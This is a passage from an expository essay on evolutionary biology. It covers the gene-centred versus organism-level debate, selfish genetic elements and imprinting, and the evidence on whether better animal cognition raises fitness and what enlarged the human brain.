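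It is less clear that non-genetic inheritance can build complicated adaptations. Selection took many generations to produce eyes, and each improvement had to last long enough for others to be added to it. In rats, the habit of licking pups often can pass from mother to daughter, but one mother that rarely licks her pups can end it. Dawkins points out that a bird may inherit a good nest site, but an accidental change to a nest does not usually reappear in the nests that the chicks build later. Human culture is the most plausible exception, because people can copy a technique accurately and then improve it.

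In *Nature* in 2014, Kevin Laland and seven colleagues argued that standard evolutionary theory neglects four things: development makes some variations more likely than others, environments directly shape traits, organisms change their own surroundings, and offspring inherit more than genes. They called their broader alternative the extended evolutionary synthesis. In the same article, Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and five colleagues replied that biologists already study all four. Darwin's last book, for instance, was about how earthworms change the soil. Wray's group thought that genes deserve their central place because such strong evidence shows that genetic change causes adaptation, and that other processes should be given a larger place when there is evidence of the same kind for them.

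The two groups disagreed about the importance of the four processes, but neither denied that the processes exist. Laland, who now publishes as Kevin Lala, returned to the argument with four co-authors in *Evolution Evolving* (2024). Dawkins published *The Genetic Book of the Dead* the same year and spent 15 pages of it attacking a remark by the physiologist Denis Noble: "Genes are used. They are not active causes."

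Noble's main scientific objection, made in *Neo-Darwinism, the modern synthesis and selfish genes*, is that organisms are robust to genetic changes. He argues that networks of other molecules compensate when a gene is changed, so watching for a change in the organism usually gives the wrong idea of what the gene does. Experiments on yeast partly support him. Most yeast strains missing a single gene grow well in ordinary laboratory broth. But in 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew such strains in hundreds of chemicals and other conditions, and found that removing a gene affected growth in at least one condition for about 97% of genes.

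Robustness makes it difficult for physiologists to work out a gene's function from one experiment. But a change that the network compensates for completely has no effect on reproduction, so selection cannot act on it under any theory. A change that matters only during droughts will spread or disappear depending on its effects then.

In *Philosophical Dead Ends*, a review of Dawkins's book, the philosopher John Dupré (2024) complains that Dawkins read Noble as denying that genes affect the body at all. Dupré thinks that genes, organisms and much else all cause evolution, and that nobody has shown what would make one of them "fundamental". This seems right to me, and it gives Dawkins and Noble much less to quarrel about. Biologists can still concentrate on genes when genetic differences explain what they are studying.

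Noble also makes the broader charge that selfish-gene theory cannot be tested. *Evolution beyond neo Darwinism* (2015) claims that no experiment could distinguish between "selfish genes" and a completely opposite interpretation of the same findings. *Responsibility for the use of Language* repeats the charge and argues that the distinction between replicator and vehicle does not hold, because only a complete living cell can replicate itself. But a replicator in Dawkins's sense need not copy itself unaided. Spiegelman's RNA could not, and selection still changed it. The charge of untestability is fair against the general claim that any case of selection can be described in terms of genes, but not where counting a gene's copies and counting an animal's offspring lead to different predictions.

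### Where do genes and organisms give different answers?

Normally each of an animal's two alleles of a gene has an equal chance of reaching any one of its offspring. Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that increase their own chance of being inherited, even when they are useless or harmful to the animal. Some copy themselves into new places in the genome. Others get into more than half of the sperm or eggs, a process called meiotic drive.

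Suppose a male mouse has a driving allele that reaches 90% of his offspring but reduces their number from ten to six. The allele leaves 5.4 copies on average, while an ordinary allele in a healthy male leaves 5. If we counted only offspring, we would expect the driving allele to disappear, but it will spread among males as long as it reduces their number of offspring by less than four ninths.

House mice have an allele of this kind, the t-allele. Dupré uses it as evidence against Dawkins, because its effects on the genome don't fully explain how common it is. Males with two copies are sterile, which limits its spread. Lewontin and Leslie Dunn found that drive and sterility together still failed to predict its frequency. They suggested that small groups of mice died out when all their males were sterile, which removed many copies of the allele. If so, explaining the frequency of this one allele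 requires selection among alleles, mice and groups. So although the t-allele is evidence against counting only organisms as units of selection, it doesn't support counting only genes. It fits Gould's view that selection acts on genes as well as at higher levels.

In 1998 Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross studied fire ant colonies that contain many queens. Workers with a genetic variant called b killed queens that lacked it, apparently recognising them by smell, while workers without b mostly left those queens alone. The variant therefore removes competitors from the colony. Later research showed that it is a large block of linked genes. Ordinary family relatedness does not explain why workers would choose their victims by this one part of the genome. Hamilton had imagined this kind of gene in 1964, and Dawkins later called it a "green beard", after an imaginary gene that gives its bearers green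 beards and makes them kind to others who have them.

### Can genes from mothers and fathers pull the brain in different directions?

Genomic imprinting is another case where the animal as a whole is the wrong unit. Cells use both parents' copies of most genes, but for a small number, chemical marks on the DNA cause cells to use only the mother's copy or only the father's. The biologist David Haig has argued since the late 1980s that this results from a conflict over how much offspring should take from their mothers.

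Suppose a mouse fetus could take extra food that would raise its own expected number of offspring by 0.4 but reduce the total expected number for its mother's later young by 1. None of the later young have the same father as the fetus.

| Whose copies count? | Relatedness to later young | Gain minus weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alleles from the mother | 1/2 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Alleles from the father | 0 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
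| The fetus as a whole | 1/4 | 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 |

A calculation for the whole fetus implies that it should take the food, but a calculation for each allele shows that this is good for alleles from the father and bad for alleles from the mother. Selection can therefore favour opposite effects in the same body. Mice fit this prediction. Their cells use the father's copy of *Igf2*, a gene that promotes growth before birth, and the mother's copy of *Igf2r*, which helps remove the growth factor *Igf2* produces. Mice that inherit a broken *Igf2* from their father are born at about 60% of normal weight, while those that inherit it from their mother are normal size.

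Barry Keverne, Azim Surani and colleagues found in the 1990s that imprinting also affects the brain. They made mouse chimeras, animals that mixed normal cells with cells that had two sets of chromosomes from a mother and none from a father, or the reverse. They included normal cells because embryos made entirely of the unusual cells die early. They then traced where the unusual cells ended up.

Cells with only maternal chromosomes became common in the cortex and striatum, which are important for learning and planning actions, but were scarce in the hypothalamus, which helps control eating and sexual behaviour. Cells with only paternal chromosomes were common in the hypothalamus and nearby regions but scarce in the cortex. Chimeras with maternal-only cells had larger brains for their body size, and those with paternal-only cells had smaller ones.

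The experiment doesn't support the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that people inherit their intelligence from their mothers. Every normal cell in the cortex has chromosomes from both parents and uses both copies of most genes. Maternal-only cells are abnormal because they have a double dose of some imprinted genes and no working copy of others. Their distribution shows that imprinted genes affect how these brain regions develop, but not that the mother's genes build the cortex and the father's build the hypothalamus.

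Haig's theory also fits some of these results better than others. Paternal alleles that increase appetite or suckling would take more from the mother, which would explain their influence on the hypothalamus. It is much less obvious why a larger cortex would benefit maternal alleles. Keverne came to favour a different explanation for some imprinted genes, in which selection matched the fetus's development to its mother's behaviour.

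We also don't know how widely imprinting affects the brain. In 2010, Christopher Gregg and colleagues reported signs of imprinting at more than 1,300 places in the mouse genome that were active in the brain. Two years later, Brian DeVeale and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that most of the new cases were false positives. The smaller number of genes known to be imprinted can still have large effects. In people, losing the father's contribution from one region of chromosome 15 causes Prader–Willi syndrome, in which babies suckle weakly and later develop an extreme appetite. Losing the mother's contribution from the same region causes Angelman syndrome, which includes severe intellectual disability and little or no speech.

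### What difference does the unit make to explaining minds?

Most alleles that affect learning or reasoning can leave more copies only by helping their bearers or their bearers' relatives to reproduce, so counting alleles gives the same result as counting organisms. A biologist who rejects the gene-centred view could therefore accept the account of when learning beats an innate rule, or Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, without changing any of the numbers.

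The exceptions weaken Daeyeol Lee's comparison of genes to a principal and the brain to its agent. The same appetite can benefit alleles from the father and harm alleles from the mother, so a body's genes do not share one set of interests as a single principal would. The known conflicts mostly concern growth, feeding and care, and there is little evidence that they explain why some animals reason better than others.

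Inheritance outside the genes matters more in practice. A skilled mother's daughters may be skilled because they inherited her alleles, copied her behaviour or received better care. If skilled animals have more offspring, the covariance in the Price equation will be positive in all three cases, but only the first would support a gene-centred explanation of their skill. Researchers can separate these possibilities by moving young between families, as Francis and colleagues did with rats, or by comparing relatives raised apart.

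Selection can favour intelligence for the problems it solves only if better learners and problem-solvers have more offspring, at least indirectly. This is true whether selection acts on organisms (Gould), colonies (Wilson) or genes (Dawkins). None of the objections settles whether better learners and problem-solvers do have more offspring, and biologists can find out only by testing animals and then counting their young.

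## Do animals with better cognition leave more offspring?

Sometimes they do, but most tests have found no clear link. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, searched for studies in which researchers gave animals a cognitive test and then recorded how well the same animals survived or reproduced. They found 45 studies of 26 species, with 211 reported relationships between a cognitive measure and a measure of fitness. Of these, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. In 48, animals that learned faster, remembered more accurately or controlled their impulses better had higher fitness, and in the remaining 14 they had lower fitness.

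Of the 211 relationships, 153 come from 16 bird species. Most of the tests were artificial puzzles, such as learning which colour marks the food. Researchers use these puzzles because they are the same for every animal and reduce the effects of past experience. But selection acts on what animals do in their normal lives, and a bird that is good at remembering where it hid its seeds may be no better than others at remembering which colour marks the food.

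### How much can a count of significant results tell us?

Madden and colleagues planned a meta-analysis, which would have combined the effect sizes into one estimate. After reading the studies closely, they doubted it would give reliable conclusions, so they used vote-counting instead. They counted each relationship as positive or negative if the original researchers reported it as statistically significant, and as neutral otherwise.

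Researchers usually call a result significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real relationship. If cognition never affected fitness, and researchers published all their results, we would expect about 11 of the 211 relationships to be significant, with five or six in each direction. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why 48 were positive instead of five or six.

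But vote-counting ignores the size of an effect and counts a study that fails to detect one as neutral. Suppose the true correlation between learning and number of offspring is 0.2, which is modest but large enough to matter. A study of 40 animals would find a significant result only about 23% of the time, and a study of 200 about 81% of the time. Most published results could therefore be neutral even if every species had a real effect of this size.

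But in that case, larger studies should find significant results more often, and Madden and colleagues found that they do so less often. The most likely explanation is that small studies are easier to publish when they find something. Caution is also warranted because 43 of the 62 significant relationships came with a restriction, such as applying to only one sex or age group. None of the researchers had preregistered their analyses (publicly recorded them in advance), so readers cannot tell which restrictions the researchers had predicted and which they found by searching the data.

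The review also found links with survival more often than with reproduction. After allowing for sample size and other differences between studies, Madden and colleagues estimated that a test had a 43% chance of finding a significant link with survival, but only a 9% chance with reproduction. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 18–73% and 2–25%.

This seems to count against the idea that cognition evolved because it helps animals reproduce, but the studies measured reproduction poorly. None counted all of an animal's lifetime offspring. The best counted the young that reached independence in a single year, although many of the species breed for several years. A bird that raises an average number of chicks each year but lives twice as long as its neighbours would count as average in such a study.

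### Could selection be too weak to see, or already finished?

Comparing living animals can also miss selection that has already removed most of the variation in a trait. Every living deer has a heart, so having one can't correlate with leaving offspring, even though a deer without a heart would leave none. Similarly, if nearly all members of a species carry the alleles for a useful kind of memory, the remaining differences in that memory may have little to do with fitness.

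Weak selection is also hard to detect because its effect is small compared with the ordinary variation in offspring number. An allele that improves problem-solving might give its bearers 1% more offspring. In a simple model where each individual has one copy of the gene and passes it to all its offspring, the allele would rise from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. If animals have five offspring on average, with a standard deviation of three, researchers would have to count the offspring of about 56,000 animals with the allele and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

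No field study comes near that size. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies of this kind last two or three years, and most have small samples. They could easily miss a rare event, such as a severe drought, in which good decisions save lives. In social species, the decisions of a few skilled members may benefit the whole group, which would reduce the difference in reproductive success between those members and the rest.

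So the neutral results neither refute nor support the gene-centred account of cognition. Better cognition may increase the number of offspring by too little to measure, but these results are not evidence that it does.

### What have researchers found in wild animals?

Some of the best evidence comes from mountain chickadees, small North American birds that hide food and depend on finding it again in winter. Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues found that birds with better scores on spatial memory tests were more likely to survive the winter. Sol and colleagues also report that differences in this kind of memory are highly heritable. The evidence is convincing because the tests measure an ability that the birds need and that survivors can pass on.

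A good memory may also help male chickadees reproduce. *Male chickadees with better spatial cognition sire more extra-pair young* links better spatial memory in males to fathering more chicks with females other than their partners. One of its reviewers pointed out that nobody had directly shown that males with better memories mated more often. Their advantage might instead arise after mating, for example if their sperm were more successful.

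Wild grey mouse lemurs, small primates from Madagascar, show why better cognition can benefit animals without making their species more intelligent. In a study published in 2023, Claudia Fichtel and colleagues gave 198 of them four cognitive tests and two personality tests, then tracked their survival. Lemurs with better cognitive scores lived longer. Heavier lemurs and those that explored more also lived longer, but the lemurs that explored more tended to have worse cognitive scores. Fichtel's group suggested that some lemurs gather information slowly and accurately while others are fast and careless, and that both strategies may work about equally well.

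Ella Cole and colleagues reported in 2012 that female great tits able to solve a food puzzle laid larger clutches but were also more likely to desert their nests, so solving the puzzle brought no clear overall advantage. Researchers who counted only eggs would have concluded that selection favoured the solvers.

Some results show the opposite. Madden and different colleagues tested young pheasants in captivity before releasing them. In one test, the birds learned which cue led to food, then had to relearn this when the researchers switched the cues. Birds that were slower to relearn survived longer in the wild. Perhaps sticking to habits that have worked is safer for a pheasant, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

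An ability that helps animals reproduce will not evolve unless it is heritable. In a 2018 study of 56 wild Australian magpies, Benjamin Ashton and colleagues found that females with higher combined scores on four cognitive tests raised more young. But Sol and colleagues note that later work on the species found no significant heritable variation in learning. If magpies learn well mainly because of how they grew up, the good learners could raise more chicks every year without the next generation learning any better, as with Dawkins's fast runners.

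A weakness of this negative result is that a bird's score also depends on how hungry or frightened it is, and this noise makes heritability look lower than it is. Estimates can also be too high, because parents and offspring may resemble each other through living in the same place.

### Do females prefer cleverer males?

An animal can also have more offspring by winning mates. Sexual selection results from competition for mates or from mates' choices, and some biologists think it strongly influences cognition.

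*An integrative measure of cognitive performance, but not individual task performance* links captive male budgerigars' combined score on several tests to the number of nestlings they fledged, but reports no such link for any single test. This might mean that general ability matters, or only that an average of several scores contains less noise than any one of them.

A correlation like this does not show whether cognition caused the males' success. In 2019 Jiani Chen and colleagues tested for a causal effect in budgerigars. They let females choose between two males, then trained the less popular male to open food containers. After watching him open the containers while the other male failed, the females spent more time with him. Because the researchers had chosen which males to train, the females were responding to the apparent skill. But the experiment measured time spent near a male, not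 offspring, and chicks could not genetically inherit a skill their father gained through training.

Researchers can get closer to an answer by counting the offspring of males that provide no care. Mosquitofish are small freshwater fish whose males do nothing for their offspring after mating. In *Paternity analysis reveals sexual selection on cognitive performance in mosquitofish*, Vinogradov, Fox and colleagues (2025) tested males' cognitive performance in the laboratory, then moved them to outdoor ponds to compete for females. They used DNA to identify the fathers of 2,430 offspring.

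The main analysis covered the 92 genotyped males that survived eight weeks in 11 ponds with plenty of food and no predators. Differences in their reproductive success therefore came mostly from mating and fertilisation, not from survival. Only 40 had any offspring. The analysis was preregistered, unlike those of the studies in Madden's review.

| What the test measured | Average correlation with a male's share of offspring |
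|---|---|
| Finding the way through a maze to females | 0.28 |
| Giving up on a transparent barrier after experience of it | 0.27 |
| Giving up on the barrier at the first encounter | −0.35 |
| Learning which of two visual cues marks the females' location | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Relearning after the cues are switched | 0.18 (not significant) |
| All five measures combined | 0.16 (not significant) |

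Vinogradov and colleagues placed a barrier between a male and a group of females, so he had to stop trying to swim straight at them and go round it. Males that persisted longest on their first attempt fathered more offspring, but so did males that wasted the least time on later attempts. The researchers suggest that impulsiveness helps when a male first meets a female, and that self-control helps when he pursues the same one for a long time. This is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a result that was the opposite of what they had predicted.

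In budgerigars, only the combined score predicted reproduction, whereas in mosquitofish three single measures predicted it and the combined score did not. The fish's scores on different tests were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.14, so there was little sign of a general intelligence that female choice or competition between males could favour. Male mosquitofish seem to benefit from particular abilities, one of which is closer to stubbornness than to intelligence. Good physical condition could also explain why some males both navigate better and mate more, although the researchers controlled for body size, boldness and inbreeding.

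### What happens if males stop competing?

Another approach is to remove a selection pressure and see whether cognition declines. In *Male cognitive performance declines in the absence of sexual selection*, Hollis and Kawecki (2014) did this by dividing a laboratory population of fruit flies into six. In three populations, they paired each female with one randomly chosen male in every generation, which prevented males from competing for mates and females from choosing them. In the other three, five males and five females mated freely in each vial. They tested the flies after about 100 generations.

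Males from the monogamous populations were as quick as the others to mate with a lone receptive female. But when a receptive female was among five that had recently mated and would refuse them, the typical monogamous male took 19 minutes (75%) longer to mate. Males normally learn from failed courtships to avoid the scent of unreceptive females. After 20 minutes, 88% of the males from the competitive populations were courting the receptive female, compared with 62% of the monogamous males.

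The decline extended beyond courtship. Hollis and Kawecki exposed flies to two odours, shook them during one, and an hour later let them choose between the two. Males from the competitive populations scored 0.42 for avoiding the odour paired with shaking, while monogamous males scored 0.17. Both groups reacted equally strongly to the odours before training, so the difference was not due to a weaker sense of smell in the monogamous males.

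This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers controlled the selection and the same decline occurred in three separate populations. It shows that competition between males had been maintaining their ability to learn, but not that selection favoured poor learning once the competition stopped. The males may have evolved to put fewer resources into an ability they no longer needed, but harmful mutations could instead have accumulated because selection no longer removed them. Alleles that helped females but impaired males' learning may also have spread.

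Females had also lost their choice of mates, yet their learning did not decline. Learning must either have helped them in some other way, perhaps in competing for food or places to lay eggs, or have been little burden to them. Hollis warned in Science News' *Rivalry helps fruit flies maintain brainpower* against concluding that "monogamy makes men dumb".

The monogamous populations also had higher net reproductive output than the competitive ones. Learning could still help individual males to reproduce, because fitness is relative. A male who finds a receptive female sooner fathers offspring that his rivals would otherwise have fathered, but if every male becomes better at finding females, the females lay no more eggs than before. Selection can therefore favour a cognitive ability that does not increase the population's total number of offspring, or even reduces it.

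*Sexual selection and the evolution of male and female cognition*, by Baur, d'Amour and Berger, describes a similar experiment on seed beetles that ran for 35 generations. Males had to find and recognise females, while females had to find suitable seeds for their eggs. Each beetle did its task three times so the researchers could measure learning. Males from the populations with competition were better at finding mates than monogamous males, but they did not learn faster. Females from those populations were no better at finding seeds and showed signs of learning less well.

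The beetle experiment partly tested a broader form of Geoffrey Miller's theory that human minds evolved as courtship displays. In this form, competition for mates should raise general cognitive ability. Baur and colleagues found a gain only in the task that decided which males mated. They suggest that some alleles improve cognition in one sex and harm it in the other, which would also help explain why populations keep so much genetic variation in cognition.

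Fruit flies' cognition can also change within their own lifetimes in response to rivals. Rouse, McDowall and colleagues (2020), in *Social competition stimulates cognitive performance in a sex-specific manner*, housed flies for ten days either alone or with one other fly of the same sex. Males housed with a male of their own species became better than solitary males at picking out a virgin among mated females and at learning to avoid an odour. Males housed with a male of a distantly related species did not improve at either task. Females improved at odour learning only after living with a female of the other species, although this contact also changed which odours they preferred.

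The flies did not evolve in this experiment, because they all came from the same stock and the researchers did not breed from them. Rouse and colleagues nevertheless regard it as evidence that competition for mates drives the evolution of cognition. It fits that idea, since a male that improves his learning only when rivals are around would avoid the drawbacks of better learning at other times. But the researchers did not count offspring, so they did not show that the benefits of the improvement outweighed its drawbacks.

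### Can breeders produce better learners?

Researchers can also select directly for cognition through breeder selection, in which they set the criteria and control reproduction. This can show whether a population has the genetic variation needed to evolve better learning, and what else changes as learning improves.

In experiments reported in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They offered the flies orange and pineapple media for laying eggs, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both media without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the medium that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which medium to avoid therefore left more descendants. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected populations were clearly better than the unselected ones at avoiding the medium that had been bitter.

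Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that larvae from the better-learning populations competed less well when food was scarce. Other experiments found that flies selected for learning had lifespans about 15% shorter, and that flies selected for long life became worse at learning when young. So a gene for better learning could become rarer in a crowded vial where the larvae have little food and nothing useful to learn.

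Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. Within two generations, the large-brained lines had brains about 9% bigger, relative to body size, than the small-brained lines. In results published in 2013, large-brained females were better at learning to use the number of symbols on a card to find food, but large-brained males were not. Large-brained guppies also had smaller guts, and their first broods contained 19% fewer young.

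The same team later put guppies from both lines into artificial streams with a predatory fish. After five months, the survival rate was 13.5% higher for large-brained females than for small-brained females, while brain size made no clear difference to male survival. If we multiply the two effects, a large-brained female would leave 0.81 × 1.135 = 0.92 times as many young as a small-brained one, so her better survival would not make up for her smaller brood. This estimate is rough because a surviving female can have several more broods, and the size of the first may not predict the size of later ones. We therefore can't tell from either effect alone whether large brains would spread in a stream.

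The drawbacks of better learning vary. *What are the costs of learning?* describes wasps that lay their eggs in other insects. Ten generations of selection produced wasps that readily learned associations, with no change in brain size and only modest trade-offs. By contrast, *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that selecting fruit flies for learning changed their climbing instead.

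Some of the flies that Mery and Kawecki started with already carried alleles for better learning, yet those alleles had not replaced the alternatives before the researchers began selecting for learning. This is puzzling if better learning is always an advantage. The simplest explanation is that under ordinary laboratory conditions its benefits had not outweighed its disadvantages.

### Does reproductive pressure favour intelligence in general?

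The experiments show that selection can improve learning and that competition can maintain it, but not that the better thinkers in a population generally leave more offspring. The advantage depends on the ability, the animal's sex and the environment, and the same ability may help an animal survive while reducing the number of young it has at a time.

One finding in Madden's review favours the broader claim. Tests of broad abilities such as problem-solving had an estimated 34% chance of showing a significant link with fitness, compared with 9% for tests of specific abilities such as colour learning. Flexible problem-solving is what most people mean by intelligence, and perhaps selection acts on it more consistently than on its parts. But solving a puzzle also takes persistence, strength and a willingness to approach strange objects. A bold bird that keeps pulling at a lever may get the food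 first and also raise more chicks, without being any better at reasoning. Only 17 of the 211 relationships in the review involved a general score from several tests, which is too few to settle the question.

A convincing test would have to measure a cognitive ability separately from boldness and motivation, show that the ability is heritable, and count offspring over whole lifetimes in a large population. The chickadee research comes closest, although it concerns one specialised ability, memory for places.

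Reproductive pressure acts on every species, including bacteria and trees, but most species have never evolved much flexible problem-solving. The pressure therefore cannot by itself explain why a few species became so much more intelligent than the rest. The explanation has to come from whatever made intelligence unusually useful, or its drawbacks unusually small, in those few species.

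## Which pressures enlarged the human brain?

Humans are the most extreme example of a species in which the benefits of a large brain outweighed its drawbacks. Biologists have suggested that our ancestors needed larger brains to find food, to deal with one another, to attract mates or to raise helpless infants. These explanations are hard to choose between because brains like ours evolved only once, so there are no other cases to compare.

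### How much did the brain grow, and when?

Hominins are humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. The australopiths, early hominins that walked upright in Africa, had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) estimate that brain size has since roughly tripled over four million years. Larger bodies explain only part of this increase. Australopith brains were about twice the size expected for their bodies, while ours are more than five times the expected size.

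Skulls of *Homo habilis* from about two million years ago held between 500 and 800 cubic centimetres, and those of Asian *Homo erectus* commonly held about 1,000. Early Neanderthal skulls from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, which are about 400,000 years old, averaged 1,241 cubic centimetres, and several Neanderthal skulls from the last 100,000 years held between 1,600 and 1,700. The average woman's brain today weighs about 1.3 kilograms.

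Whatever enlarged our ancestors' brains did not have the same effect on all other hominins. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain little bigger than an australopith's, and *Homo floresiensis* survived in Indonesia until much more recently with an even smaller one.

### Did finding food require a larger brain?

According to the ecological account, hominins that were better at finding and extracting food had more energy for growth and reproduction. Food is harder to get when it is scattered, ripens at different times or lies inside a shell, so animals that eat such food gain more from remembering places and learning techniques.

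In 1981 Katharine Milton compared spider monkeys and howler monkeys that live in the same forest in Panama. The two have similar body weights, but spider monkeys live mainly on ripe fruit, which is scattered and soon gone, while howlers eat many more leaves. The spider monkey's brain weighs about 107 grams and the howler's about 50.

In 2017, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham compared more than 140 primate species. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than those of leaf-eaters. Group size and other measures of social life did not predict brain size. This is the best comparative evidence for the ecological account.

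The main difficulty is that fruit contains more usable energy than leaves. Switching to fruit might have given a monkey species enough energy to support a larger brain, which then evolved for some other reason.

It is also unclear why only hominins evolved such high intelligence. Anna Dornhaus points out in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that many other large mammals live on the African savannah, but none evolved anything like human intelligence. This is a good objection to explanations based on the savannah in general, but a weaker one to explanations based on particular foods, since zebras, for example, do not crack nuts or break open bones for marrow.

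### Did hominins need to outwit one another?

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that finding food is rarely hard enough to explain how intelligent primates are. He thought that dealing with other members of the group was harder, because they respond to what an animal does, as a chess opponent does. If some animals become better at deceiving their rivals, selection will favour rivals that are better at detecting deception. Social problems therefore get harder as the animals get better at solving them, while finding food does not, or at least not as quickly.

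The anthropologist Robin Dunbar provided the best-known evidence in 1992. He found that primates whose neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) is large relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups, and proposed that the ability to keep track of relationships limits group size. He extended the trend to humans and predicted groups of about 150.

This evidence has weakened. Besides DeCasien's negative result, Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton analysed two large sets of primate data in 2017 and found little effect of group size. They did find links with diet and the size of an animal's range, but the results depended on which measurements of brain size they used, even for the same species. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues recalculated Dunbar's prediction for humans, and one of their methods gave a 95% interval of 4 to 520 people. Dornhaus adds that group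 size and social complexity predict cognition poorly in carnivores, birds and insects.

Group size may also be the wrong thing to measure. A group of five contains ten pairs and a group of 50 contains 1,225, but the number of pairs matters only to animals that pay attention to who gets on with whom. A wildebeest can live in an enormous herd without knowing any of its neighbours. Poor results for group size therefore count against Dunbar's version of the social account more than against Humphrey's.

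Comparisons between living species cannot establish which pressures enlarged the human brain. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, report some support for both ecological and social accounts, and for a third in which cognition helps animals cope with unfamiliar conditions. They also warn that correlations do not identify causes, and that researchers have to infer past environments from present ones. A correlation between group size and brain size, for example, could arise because large groups favoured large brains or because large brains allowed animals to live in large groups.

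### Did mates prefer cleverness?

In *The Mating Mind* (2000), Geoffrey Miller argued that much of human intelligence evolved through courtship. So many genes help build a brain that harmful mutations are likely to impair it. Someone who is funny, eloquent or inventive therefore shows potential partners that they carry relatively few such mutations. Children of people who prefer these displays tend to inherit both the preference and the ability, so the two can increase together, even if the displays do nothing for survival.

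Dornhaus thinks sexual selection may be the most plausible explanation of the human brain. It would explain why the brain grew quickly, why no related species has one like it, and why early humans did not become more numerous as their brains grew. But the last point does not favour sexual selection in particular, because when food is limited, better foragers can also replace worse ones without the population growing.

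She also says that a scientific explanation of human intelligence should predict how intelligent other species will be. Sexual selection does badly on this test because, in her account, the trait a species exaggerates is largely arbitrary. If primates might just as easily have evolved enormous tails, the theory does little to explain why they evolved large brains.

Some evidence suggests that people find intelligence attractive. Khatib (2026), in *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms*, describes a study in which 204 women watched videos of 15 men whose intelligence and creativity the researchers had tested. Both qualities made the men more appealing, for short relationships as well as long ones. But the study measured women's ratings of videos rather than their actual choices of fathers for their children, and 15 men is a small sample. Khatib calls the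 evidence on human mate choice scarce.

Two facts about human brains also fit the theory poorly. First, women's brains are as exceptional as men's, whereas peahens lack the peacock's train. Miller answers that men and women both choose their partners carefully. Second, the brain grows early, which is harder to explain. Courtship ornaments usually develop around sexual maturity, but children's brains reach at least 90% of adult size by about the age of seven, after years of using energy that could have gone into the growth of the rest of the body. A long period of learning could explain this early growth, but then learning would account for much of what the theory attributes to courtship.

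### Could helpless infants have favoured cleverer parents?

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, proposed that reproduction itself created the pressure for larger brains. A baby's head can only grow to a certain size before birth, so if adult brains become larger, babies must be born at an earlier stage of development. Such babies are more helpless, and keeping them alive takes more intelligence. In their account, selection therefore favours parents with still larger brains, whose babies must be born even earlier.

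In Piantadosi and Kidd's account, each increase in brain size makes the next generation harder to raise, so selection for the ability to raise children could continue to enlarge the brain even if nothing else in the environment changed. Finding food and avoiding predators also help an animal to reproduce, but predators do not become more dangerous because the animal's brain has grown.

To check that this could work, they built a model with three steps:

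1. A child whose head will have radius R as an adult has a head of radius g = R·exp(−37.1·e^(−0.42x)) centimetres at x months after conception.
2. The chance of surviving birth at T months is 1/(1 + e^(g − 5.48)), which falls quickly once the head is larger than 5.48 centimetres, a typical size for a newborn.
3. The chance of surviving childhood is exp(−0.4M/I), where M is the number of months from birth to maturity and I is the parent's intelligence.

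The table gives the chance of surviving both birth and childhood when parents and children have the same adult head size. The parent's head radius is the measure of intelligence, as in Piantadosi and Kidd's own map of survival chances.

| Age at birth | Adult head radius 8.4 cm | Adult head radius 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months after conception | 52% | 50% |
| 7.5 months after conception | 55% | 60% |

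Larger heads reduce survival among babies born at nine months, because the extra deaths at birth outweigh the benefit of cleverer parents, but they increase survival among babies born at seven and a half months. Earlier birth raises survival by ten percentage points in the larger-headed population, compared with three in the smaller-headed one. Each trait therefore makes the other more advantageous.

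But the loop does not start by itself. In simulations of 1,000 individuals over 100 generations, populations with small brains and late births tended to evolve even smaller brains and later births. Only those that began with fairly large brains and early births kept evolving larger brains and earlier births. Piantadosi and Kidd accept that something else must have brought our ancestors to that starting point.

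The model also simplifies growth. Its growth equation implies that every child reaches 99% of adult head size about 20 months after conception, and the model treats the child as mature from then on. Real children depend on adults for many more years.

Piantadosi and Kidd tested the idea by comparing 23 genera (groups of closely related species) of non-human primates. They used age at weaning as a measure of how helpless infants are, and compared it with scores that combined many earlier tests of primate cognition. The correlation was strong, with a Kendall's τ of 0.62. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 81% of pairs of genera, the one that weaned its young later also had the higher score. The relationship remained after they allowed for shared ancestry. They then controlled for brain size, body weight and similar measures in 18 separate analyses. Weaning age was statistically significant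 in 16 of them and fell just short in the other two.

In *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain*, a commentary on the paper, Dunsworth (2016) noted that humans do not fit this pattern. People in traditional societies wean their children at two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of our size. Human children still depend on adults for food long after weaning, so weaning age is a poor measure of how much care they need. The general idea can therefore still hold, but the primate correlation cannot simply be extended to humans.

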